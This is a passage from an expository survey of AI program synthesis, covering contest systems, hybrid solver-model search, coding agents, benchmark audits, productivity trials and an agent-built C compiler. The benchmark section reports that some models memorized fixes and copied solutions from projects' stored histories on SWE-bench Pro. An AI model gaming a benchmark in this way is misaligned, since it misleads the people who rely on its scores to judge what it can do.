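| Variables partway through the loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

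These programs are much harder than the five-line functions of MBPP, so 93 percent is a far larger advance on 2021 than the difference in scores. Even a model that hardly reasons before answering now does better on them than the Google model did on the easy MBPP functions. Models still have difficulty predicting the results of long runs. In the most extreme case, a library routine for network problems, the best model got 6 of 120 predictions right and the others got none. A coding agent can avoid this problem by running the program.

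Training models to predict what programs do improves that skill quickly. Meta trained its Code World Model, CWM, on records of what Python programs do at each step. In an experiment with a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version, training on those records raised its score on an output-prediction test from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that models with such training can also reliably predict how their own programs will run, which earlier models could not do. But the training did not make the smaller CWM better at repairing real software, where its score went from 18.6 to 18.4 percent. Similarly, Austin and colleagues found in 2021 that fine-tuning their largest model to predict outputs raised the share of programming problems it solved by only a few percentage points.

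## General models against specialized ones

Codex and the Google model, the two language models measured in 2021, were both trained on general text and code, so their scores do not show how much the general text contributed.

### Did the general text matter?

Starting from a GPT model made Codex train faster but gave it no other benefit. This surprised Chen and colleagues, because they planned to give Codex its tasks in English, which GPT models already handled well. They guessed that the collection of Python files was so large that starting from GPT made no other difference.

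Codex did not need general text, which is some evidence against the view that models learned to program because they had been trained on text about everything else. But next-token prediction on Python files is still a general method, and only the training data is specialized. Python files also contain a good deal of English in comments, docstrings and names such as `is_prime`, so a model trained only on them still learns how programmers describe what they want.

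The evidence for this finding is also thin. Chen and colleagues reported it in a few sentences without scores. Their problems were short functions that required hardly any knowledge of the world, and GPT models of similar size scored near zero on them, so Codex could have gained little programming skill from them. Training on general text might have helped more with a payroll program, which depends on facts about taxes and calendars.

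Other researchers could not repeat the experiment, because OpenAI did not release Codex or its data. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) trained a model called PolyCoder only on code, using 254 gigabytes in 12 programming languages. Training took about six weeks on a single machine with eight graphics processors. They compared PolyCoder with GPT-Neo, a model of the same size trained on a broad mixture of text, and with CodeParrot, which was trained only on Python. The table gives each model's HumanEval score and training data.

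| Model | Parameters | All tokens read | Code tokens | Python tokens | 1 try | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder | 2.7 billion | 39 billion | 39 billion | 2.5 billion | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 420 billion | 31.9 billion | 4.3 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| CodeParrot | 1.5 billion | 26 billion | 26 billion | 26 billion | 3.6% | 15.0% |
| GPT-Neo, smaller | 1.3 billion | 380 billion | 28.8 billion | 3.9 billion | 4.8% | 16.3% |
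| Codex, small | 0.3 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion | 13.2% | 36.3% |

GPT-Neo, trained on a mix of text and code, scores slightly higher than PolyCoder in the first two rows, but it was also trained on more Python, the only language that HumanEval tests. PolyCoder was still improving when the researchers ran out of computing time and stopped at about half the usual length of training. Comparing CodeParrot with the smaller GPT-Neo is more informative. CodeParrot was trained on almost seven times as much Python and still scored lower, which suggests that the other text, or the code in other languages, helped GPT-Neo.

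The last row weakens all of these comparisons. The small Codex had a fifth of CodeParrot's parameters and was trained on a similar collection of Python files, yet it solved more than three times as many problems with one try at each. Its training covered nearly four times as many tokens and started from a GPT model, and the two teams used different training settings. If Chen and colleagues were right that starting from a GPT model did not matter, then the amount and details of training had a larger effect than the mixture of training data.

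Xu and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted unseen code, using *perplexity*, which expresses cross-entropy as a number of equally likely candidates. Lower is better. For C, the largest language in PolyCoder's training data, PolyCoder's perplexity was 2.33, against 2.55 for Codex and 3.69 for GPT-Neo. For Python, which made up much less of PolyCoder's training data, GPT-Neo did better, with 3.00 against PolyCoder's 3.18. For models of this size, the training data in a given language mattered more than whether the rest of the data was code or prose.

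Larger training sets later made the choice between general and specialized models less pressing. Code made up only a small share of the general training mixture for Olmo 3 in 2025, but the mixture still contained four times as much code as Codex's training data and ten times as much as PolyCoder's.

### A million programs per problem

Developers can also specialize the steps that follow training. Most of this work was on programming contests, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct. The best-known early system was DeepMind's AlphaCode, from 2022. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), AlphaCode and its successor generated up to a million programs per problem and submitted ten.

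If a model writes a correct program once in a thousand tries, a million samples contain about a thousand correct programs, and the hard part is finding one of them among the 999,000 wrong ones.

AlphaCode first discarded programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, as Chen and colleagues had done with Codex. It then ran the remaining programs on new inputs whose correct outputs were unknown, and grouped together programs that gave the same outputs. Correct programs must produce matching outputs, but wrong ones can fail in many different ways, so programs in a large group are likely to be correct. Older synthesizers had pruned their searches in a similar way. AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and did better than about 85 percent of the competitors on Codeforces.

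People designed every step of this procedure except the writing of the programs. It tested whether such engineering would remain useful as the models improved.

### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI compared general and specialized models using three of its systems. The first, o1, was a *reasoning model*, trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and it could run code while it worked. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students, OpenAI built a specialized version called o1-ioi by continuing the reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with an emphasis on C++, and adding a hand-designed procedure for choosing what to submit.

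The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each, divided into subtasks with different limits on the input, and a contestant may submit 50 programs per problem. OpenAI's system made a separate version of the problem statement for each subtask and sampled 10,000 programs for each version. The model then wrote programs that generate random test inputs and validators that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules. The system ran the 10,000 programs on 256 inputs that had each passed at least 75 percent of the validators. It grouped the programs by their outputs and ranked the groups using a learned score with penalties for failed tests. OpenAI tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.

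The third system, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and had no selection procedure designed for contests. The table shows the three systems' ratings in simulated Codeforces contests, which work like chess ratings. The last column gives the share of competitors rated below each system.

| System | Rating | Competitors below |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11% |
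| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra coding practice only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, dropping programs that fail the problem's own examples | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

Specialization raised o1's rating by 541 points. More than half of that gain came from the simplest step, discarding programs that fail the examples in the problem, while more elaborate grouping and ranking added 122 points. o3 was rated another 510 points higher without any of this specialization.

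At the olympiad, o1-ioi competed under the contestants' rules and scored 213 of 600 points, about the middle of the field. Fifty submissions per problem chosen at random would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the same system would have scored 362, just above the gold medal line. The system had therefore generated better programs than it submitted, and its selection procedure recovered only a little over a quarter of the points between random and perfect choice.

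OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. The team gave o3 each problem whole, sampled 1,024 answers and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. o3 did part of the older procedure on its own. When a fast algorithm was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but obviously correct, ran both on small random inputs and compared the results. In Sketch, users had supplied the slow reference program as the specification.

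OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had made the hand-engineered procedure unnecessary, but the comparison does not isolate that cause. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and the version tested on the olympiad problems also had more recent training data. To isolate the effect of generality, OpenAI would have had to run o3 with and without the o1-ioi procedure, or give o1-ioi as much training as o3, and it reported neither. It would also be a stretch to say that o3 had no specific training in programming, since even o1 was trained to write and run code. The results do support the narrower claim that more training of the same general kind overtook a carefully built contest system within about a year.

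The extra training also helped with tasks that had no hand-built procedure. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. Contest methods like AlphaCode's depend on example tests and many submissions, and ordinary programming work often lacks both.

### The 2026 olympiad

In 2026, a specialized system achieved a better result than any general model had. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes a contest system that NVIDIA built on its general model Nemotron-3 Ultra. The system ran live during the 2026 olympiad under the contestants' time limits, submission limits and ban on internet access. It scored 535.4 of 600 points, while the best human scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. No AI system had previously beaten the top contestant on an olympiad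 problem set.

The breakdown of what each stage added comes from testing two models, Nano and Ultra, on the 2025 problems, where gold required 438.3 points. Nano has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token, and Ultra has 550 billion, with 55 billion active.

| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| General model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After fine-tuning on contest problems | 280 | 304 |
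| After reinforcement learning | 291 | not done |
| With the test-time strategy | 468 | 502 |

For the fine-tuning, the team collected 22,000 contest problems and had another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write solutions with full reasoning, 1.2 million for Nano and 478,000 for Ultra. Fine-tuning more than doubled Nano's score but raised the score of Ultra, the stronger model to begin with, by only about 31 points. Ultra with light fine-tuning beat Nano with heavy fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on this test and two others.

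Reinforcement learning added just 11 points, which seems to contradict OpenAI's experience. In NVIDIA's version, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and each program scored 1 if it earned full marks and 0 otherwise. The training compares the 16 with each other, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all of them succeed or all fail. The model could also produce 255,000 tokens of reasoning before a single program, and the program's score was the only feedback on that reasoning. The chosen version of Nano came after only 39 training steps, or about 40,000 programs. Without the fine-tuning, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the general model from 130 to about 149 points.

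NVIDIA's result therefore measures the effect of a short period of reinforcement learning on a model already fine-tuned on a strong teacher's solutions. Those solutions probably passed on some of what the teacher had gained from its own reinforcement learning, and in the table, that benefit appears under fine-tuning.

The largest gain for both models came from the test-time strategy, GenCorrect, which works in five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system submits ten that differ from one another as much as possible. The judge returns a score for each subtask. The next prompt includes these scores and three earlier programs, chosen partly for the subtasks they solved and partly for variety, and the model tries to improve on them. Nano went from 361 points after the first round to 468 after the fifth, and Ultra from 344 to 502. Taking the best result on each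 subtask from 200 unguided attempts gave almost the same scores, 461 and 505, but would have needed 200 submissions, when the limit was 50.

For the live contest, the team replaced DeepSeek as the teacher with GLM-5.2, another general model. It also stored Ultra's parameters at lower precision, which made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt result by 6.6 percentage points. The last round was raised to 1,000 programs per problem, and the model wrote generators, validators and a scoring script to choose among them, much as in the o1-ioi procedure. The run used up to 760 graphics processors. In five later runs on the same problems, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495 to 545.8. The contest-specific changes therefore added about 14 points at most, which is well within the variation between runs.

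On single attempts, the specialized models still trailed the best general models. GLM-5.2 earned 66.0 percent of the points on the 2025 olympiad problems, against 50.7 percent for the fine-tuned Ultra and 59.4 percent for the version that had learned from GLM-5.2. Ficek and colleagues did not report a score for GLM-5.2 with GenCorrect, so the 2026 result leaves open whether the special training was necessary. It does show that a hand-designed strategy can still add a great deal to a strong model. That fits the OpenAI result, in which o3 beat an older system without using a strategy, but nobody tried o3 with one.

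These specialized systems also have little in common with the purpose-built methods that researchers before 2020 expected to succeed. A general pretrained model writes every program, and a second general model wrote the training material. The specialized parts are additional training and a schedule for retrying.

### Genetic programming against GPT-4o

Older methods have also been compared directly with language models. Hernandez and colleagues ran their genetic programming system, PushGP, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on the same 25 tasks. Earlier comparisons had given examples to genetic programming systems and a description to language models. Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the description alone, the examples alone, and both together. Each system made 100 attempts per task with 200 examples, and a program had to pass all of these and 2,000 hidden ones. The second row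 below is the average over the 25 tasks, calculated from their figures.

| | PushGP, examples | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once in 100 attempts | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |
| Average share of successful attempts | 18% | 23% | 44% | 54% |

The paper's subtitle, "No Clear Winners", fits the first row. GPT-4o failed five tasks that PushGP solved, and together the two systems solved 23 of the 25. The second row shows a clearer difference. PushGP solved four of those five tasks in three or fewer of its 100 runs each, even though every run could test a great many programs. Each GPT-4o attempt was a single program, which the model could not run before submitting it.

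When both systems had only examples, the results depended on the task. On reversing every word of five or more letters in a sentence, GPT-4o succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts and PushGP in none. On returning the middle character or characters of a string, PushGP succeeded 75 times and GPT-4o 9 times. When GPT-4o also had a description of the task, it succeeded 100 times on the first and 99 on the second. Earlier work by the same group found that GPT-4o did best on problems that are common online, as one would expect of a model trained on web text. PushGP's evolutionary search has no such advantage, and it solved fewer tasks when given fewer examples, 14 with 50 examples compared with 17 with 200. GPT-4o with descriptions solved the same number either way.

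So a language model's main advantage here was that it could use the English. The comparison also used a model that was more than two years old by late 2026, had no reasoning training, and could not test its own work.

### Solvers against language models

Logic problems are a harder test for language models, because the request is a formula and the web contains few worked answers. In *Guiding Enumerative Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Li, Parsert and Polgreen (2024) gave GPT-3.5 609 problems from the SyGuS contest, of which the solver cvc5 had solved 415. They replaced the names of functions and variables with generic ones, so that a name like "max" could not reveal the answer. GPT-3.5 had up to six tries per problem, and a checker tested each answer.

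The model did better when asked to write Lisp first and then translate it into the solver's notation. Telling it that the researcher would lose their job if it failed raised its success rate by about 8 percent.

| Kind of problem | Number | cvc5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, then guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit vectors | 384 | 292 | 137 | 305 |
| Whole-number arithmetic | 87 | 43 | 54 | 65 |
| Facts about loops | 138 | 80 | 112 | 118 |
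| All | 609 | 415 | 303 | 488 |

The solver, cvc5, won overall because nearly two-thirds of the problems concern bit vectors, whose solutions are often short and unusual. GPT-3.5, a general chatbot from 2023, did better in the other two groups, even though specialists had refined cvc5 for years. Each also solved problems that the other did not, and the solutions that only GPT-3.5 found were on average 4.7 times as long as those that only cvc5 found. Unlike a search, a language model can write a long expression as easily as a short one if it follows familiar patterns.

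Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-5, on four kinds of formal problem. In all four, the specialized tools beat or roughly matched GPT-5, and they always ran faster. The researchers gave GPT-5 only one try per problem because it already ran on far more powerful hardware.

Reactive synthesis is the problem Church posed in 1957, of building machines that never stop responding to inputs. The best specialized tool, ltlsynt, produced machines for 396 of 433 specifications, in 4.6 seconds on average. GPT-5 solved 229 when it wrote its answers in one standard notation and 150 in another, and its successful answers took nearly two minutes. The gap suggests that part of the trouble was with writing the notation correctly rather than with reasoning, since 51 of its answers in the first notation contained syntax errors, against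 145 in the second.

Only 40 of GPT-5's 204 failures in the stronger notation were machines that the checker found to be wrong. In 72 cases GPT-5 used up its token allowance, and in 41 the checker ran out of time. If every failure except those 40 had been a success, GPT-5 would have solved 393 problems, about as many as ltlsynt. The experiment therefore underestimates what the model could do with more tokens and a second try. But ltlsynt's machines are correct by construction, it runs on an ordinary processor, and it solved 143 problems that no language model solved.

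Newer general models still trail specialized ones on some tasks. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on protocols, the rules for how programs exchange messages. Given one protocol, the model must write a refined version that never leaves two programs waiting for each other forever. GPT-5.5 managed this for 18 percent of the protocols in the benchmark and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 4 percent, too few to replace models fine-tuned for the task. The general models were cheaper to use. They were given prompts written for the fine-tuned models, so better prompts might have helped.

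The notation in these tasks is rare. Polgreen showed that GPT-4 made few syntax errors in Python, which is common in its training data, but many in UCLID5, a language for checking models of computer systems. To find out what kind of language the model tended to write, Polgreen's group asked it to solve 82 UCLID5 tasks in Python with an imaginary library, and told it not to worry about function names. Every answer was valid Python. The group then designed a small language that resembled those answers, and wrote software to repair and translate them. Designers of earlier small languages had considered the search for programs and the human reader, but not a model's habits.

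### Letting a model steer the search

Models and solvers have different strengths, which suggests combining them. The last column of Li and colleagues' results comes from such a hybrid. It starts its search near the language model's guess, because a wrong guess is often close to the right answer.

The method can be followed on the larger of two numbers, x and y, in an example based on Polgreen's slides. Suppose the model makes three wrong guesses:

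- if x ≥ 0 then x else y
- if x ≥ y then x else 0
- if y ≥ x then x else y

The system counts how often the guesses use each element of the language. Here x occurs six times, y four times, "if" three times and 0 twice, while 1, addition and subtraction never occur. The system then adds one to each count so that no element has zero probability. Dividing by the new total of 22 gives probabilities of 7/22 for x, 5/22 for y, 4/22 for "if", and so on. Among the comparisons, ≥ gets 4/6, and ≤ and = get 1/6 each.

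The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its parts. For the right answer, "if x ≥ y then x else y", this is

(4/22) · (4/6) · (7/22)² · (5/22)² ≈ 0.00063.

If all seven elements and all three comparisons were equally likely, the right program's probability would be about 0.00002. The three wrong guesses have made it 32 times as probable, so a search that tries probable programs first will reach it much sooner. The same counts also help the search reach longer programs. One of Li and colleagues' searches found only solutions with fewer than three operators when it ran alone, but found some with more than 20 when it could query GPT-3.5 as it ran.

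Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *HYSYNTH*, applied the same idea to tasks that users specify by examples. In one puzzle, each grey shape on a grid must take the color of the single-square shape next to it. GPT-4o failed in all ten attempts to write a correct program in the puzzle's small language. But nearly every attempt used the right operations, such as changing a color and testing whether two shapes are neighbors, and none used irrelevant ones, such as rotating a shape. Guided by these attempts, the search tried about 220,000 programs instead of 450,000 and took one minute instead of four and a half.

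The hybrid, a search guided by a language model, solved 58 percent of 299 tasks in three fields. The same search without guidance solved 40 percent, and GPT-4o alone, with 100 tries per task, solved 6 percent. On 69 tasks that rearrange tables of numbers with the TensorFlow library, GPT-4o solved none by itself, but the search it guided solved 96 percent. The guidance also replaced neural networks that earlier researchers had trained specially for that field, as Balog and colleagues did for DeepCoder. The designers still had to write a search program for each small language.

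Simple counts lose information about where each part belongs. If every guess ends by adding a period to a text, the counts make the period more likely everywhere in the program. *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) keeps the structure of the guesses. To fill a gap in an unfinished program, its search uses only guesses that have the same operations above that gap, and calculates what share of them continued in a given way. If six out of eight such guesses put a period there, the period scores 6/8 in that place. Another part of the score rewards fragments that recur across the guesses, and a fixed minimum keeps every operation available in case the guesses are misleading. On puzzles like the one with the grey shapes, this method solved 40 percent of the tasks, while the model's own guesses solved 13 percent. The models tested included GPT-4o, which was two years old by then.

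Such methods may add less as models improve. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that proves properties of programs with the help of facts suggested by a language model. The system can also generate candidate facts by conventional means, and these alone settled 75 of the 323 problems that needed suggestions. Adding them gave a net gain of 36 problems with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, 22 with Qwen2.5-7B, 15 with GPT-OSS-20B and none with GPT-OSS-120B, which generated the same facts itself and solved 97 percent of the 323 problems. The checker that proves the facts was still necessary with models of every size.

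General models can also build specialized tools. In Naik, Mathur and colleagues' *ReaComp* (2026), a coding agent reads a small set of a language model's reasoning traces from solved tasks and writes a search program for that kind of task. The program solves further tasks without a language model, and the system calls the model only for those it leaves unsolved. Researchers such as Evan Pu had once expected to build such tools by hand for every field. Most of the search programs also worked, without changes, on a problem from historical linguistics, predicting how the sounds of words changed over time. A combination of them reached 80.1 percent accuracy on it.

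## What happened when programmers used the models

Since 2021, programmers have been using language models on their own projects. Unlike contests and logic problems, this work often comes without an exact statement of the task or a way to check the answer.

### From finishing lines to finishing tasks

GitHub released Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's Codex, to a limited group of programmers in 2021 and to the public in June 2022. As a programmer typed, Copilot sent the nearby code to the model and showed a continuation, which the programmer could accept by pressing Tab. The programmer still decided what to write next and saw every line. Hindle and colleagues had hoped for a tool like this in 2012.

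Coding agents took over more of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish two kinds of agent. With the first, available from early 2025, programmers describe a task and watch while the agent edits their files and runs tests. In May 2025, GitHub introduced an agent of the second kind, which takes a task, works alone on a remote machine, and returns a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes. Someone reviews the changes and, if they are good enough, *merges* them into the project.

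An imagined run on a real request shows what an agent does. The request is to stop the login function in Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, from querying the database when the username is missing. The project is too large to fit in the prompt, so the agent writes a command that searches the files for the function's name, `authenticate`. It then opens the right file and reads the function. If no username is given, the function first looks for one under another name, because some sites use email addresses instead. Then it queries the database.

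The agent adds two lines at the top of the function that return nothing if the username or password is missing, then runs the project's tests. The unwanted query is gone, but a test in which someone logs in with an email address now fails, because the function returns before it looks for the email address. The agent reads the error message, moves the two lines below that step and runs the tests again, and they all pass. Django's programmers had put the same check in the same place.

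In Sketch, a solver supplied the inputs on which a candidate program failed. An agent relies on the project's own tests to reveal failures, so it can miss errors that the tests don't cover.

### Benchmarks made from real projects

The Django request is one of the tasks in SWE-bench, which researchers released in 2023. They collected problems that people had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project as it was before the fix. Its changes must pass hidden tests, both those that the old code failed and those that it already passed. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

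R&D World (2026) collected the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their own models in the first half of 2026, and The Decoder reported results on FrontierCode, a newer and harder test. Terminal-Bench tests an agent on tasks it carries out by typing commands.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% | 88.6% | not reported |
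| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.0% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| FrontierCode | 29.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% |

The top row is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. One task was to make a diagram tool use the type labels that programmers attach to variables. Its tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

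The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the set. An agent that worked only from the requests should therefore struggle to score much above 84 percent, although it might guess some of the hidden requirements. Memorization probably explains part of any higher score. When OpenAI's staff gave GPT-5.2 the Django task's number and part of its description, the model reproduced the fix. Every model they tested had memorized the descriptions or fixes of some tasks.

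OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because a second audit had judged about 30 percent of these tasks broken too. Some tests demanded details that the request left out, which lowers scores, and others checked too little, which raises them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

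These flaws make it hard to say what a score of 80 percent means, but they hardly account for the whole rise. In February OpenAI had found that memorized answers were much rarer on SWE-bench Pro and that no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The low scores on FrontierCode also show that some tasks were still hard for agents.

### Trials with working programmers

Randomized trials, unlike benchmarks, can directly measure how much time a tool saves programmers, because they assign access to it at random. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelancers in 2022 and asked them to write a small web server in JavaScript. The 35 people who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the 35 who finished without it took 161.

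The task suited Copilot. Participants could see the twelve tests their program had to pass, and the instructions stated which error code to return in each case. Web servers of this kind are also common in public code. The comparison leaves out the 25 people who did not finish, and several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. Still, the difference was so large that Copilot probably had some effect on this task.

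*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave a random group of its developers a tool that completes code. Across 4,867 developers, the tool increased the number of completed tasks by 26 percent. The tasks were real work, but a programmer can raise the count by splitting one job into two.

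METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, avoided that problem by having programmers list their tasks in advance. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 repairs and improvements they wanted to make, each about two hours' work, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether AI was allowed. When it was, most programmers used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

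The developers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed that it had saved them 20 percent. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that it would cut the time by nearly 40 percent. In the 2022 Copilot trial, by contrast, the freelancers underestimated the time they saved.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep familiarity with their projects and undocumented knowledge about the code. A newcomer to the same project might have gained from AI. Only 44 percent of the programmers had used Cursor before. The researchers warned that the result provided little evidence about other settings or later models.

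METR ran a second trial from August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the estimates now pointed to a speedup, but it did not trust them. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants admitted to holding back tasks they did not want to do by hand, and these were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

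| Trial | Programmers | Result with AI | Range of uncertainty (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues, three companies | 4,867 | 26% more tasks | about 6% to 46% more |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
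| METR, late 2025, new programmers | 47 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

Both ranges for the second METR trial include no effect. A later analysis of its data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)*, estimates an overall speedup of 6 percent, and between 5 and 25 percent depending on the context. The true speedup is probably higher, for the reasons METR gave, but the trial cannot show how much higher, because better tools had made the fairest test of them harder to run.

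Surveys of programmers are easier to run than trials but less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first estimate covers a period when the experienced programmers in the trial were slower with AI but believed they were faster. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

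### What companies count

Companies have much more data than researchers with 57 volunteers, but their programmers mostly choose whether to use the tools. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed Microsoft engineers who started using the command-line agents Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the first full week of January 2026. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents, based on the records of engineers who never used either. The adopters merged 24 percent more than that estimate, with a range of 14.5 to 33.7 percent, and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April.

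The same calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 gave a difference of about −1 percent, so the two groups had been following similar trends before. The calculation cannot rule out that the adopters began some unusually productive project in January. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24 percent gain is on top of any gain from those. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI appeared to gain twice as much as those who used only Claude Code. The researchers acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

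A merged pull request does not necessarily lead to a product that people use. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted successive tools, and compared each with a similar developer one year earlier. With all the tools together, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install.

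Their explanation is that people have to do something at each stage, such as reviewing, before the work moves on. If the work arriving at a stage grows by a factor A while the people there put in the same effort, the stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the fraction of a small increase in incoming work that passes through the stage, and σ measures how easily more incoming work can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ were one-half, doubling the incoming code would raise the stage's output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent. The limit would rise if models did more of the reviewing or wrote code that needed less of it.

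Other data suggest that reviewers are under strain. *Vibe Coding* cites a panel of 22,000 developers at companies that use the measurement firm Faros AI. By May 2026 individual developers' gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had all grown several times faster. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in app stores since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

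Executives most often quote the share of code that AI writes. According to *Vibe Coding*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generated and engineers approved 75 percent of the company's new code, up from more than a quarter in late 2024. In April 2025, Microsoft's Satya Nadella put the share of AI-written code at 20 to 30 percent for some projects. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. METR reported that Claude Code alone wrote about 4 percent of the changes saved on GitHub.

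These shares are good evidence that programmers now type a minority of the new code at some large companies, but poor evidence of time saved. Suppose a team writes 100 lines by hand and its agents add 300. The agents' share is 75 percent whether their 300 lines replaced weeks of work or could have been 50 lines. Google and Microsoft also sell the tools, which gives them an interest in reporting high shares. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models estimate how long engineers who use OpenAI's Codex would have needed to produce the same work without AI. It treats the estimate as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

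### Sixteen agents write a compiler

In early 2026, agents wrote a compiler, a kind of program that counted as automatic programming in the 1950s. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passes 99 percent of the tests in most standard collections for C compilers.

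Each agent ran in an endless loop. It started each session with no memory of earlier ones, read the notes that previous agents had left, and claimed a task by writing a small file, so that no other agent would take it. It then wrote code, ran tests, merged its changes with those of the other agents, and deleted the task file. The agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions and generated 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler. Most of that text was reasoning, commands and code that later versions replaced.

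Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He wrote that the agents would solve whatever problem the tests posed, so a faulty test would lead them to solve the wrong one. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then had GCC, a long-established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel failed, the error lay in the files the new compiler had compiled, and testing smaller groups of files narrowed it down. This let the agents work on different bugs at the same time.

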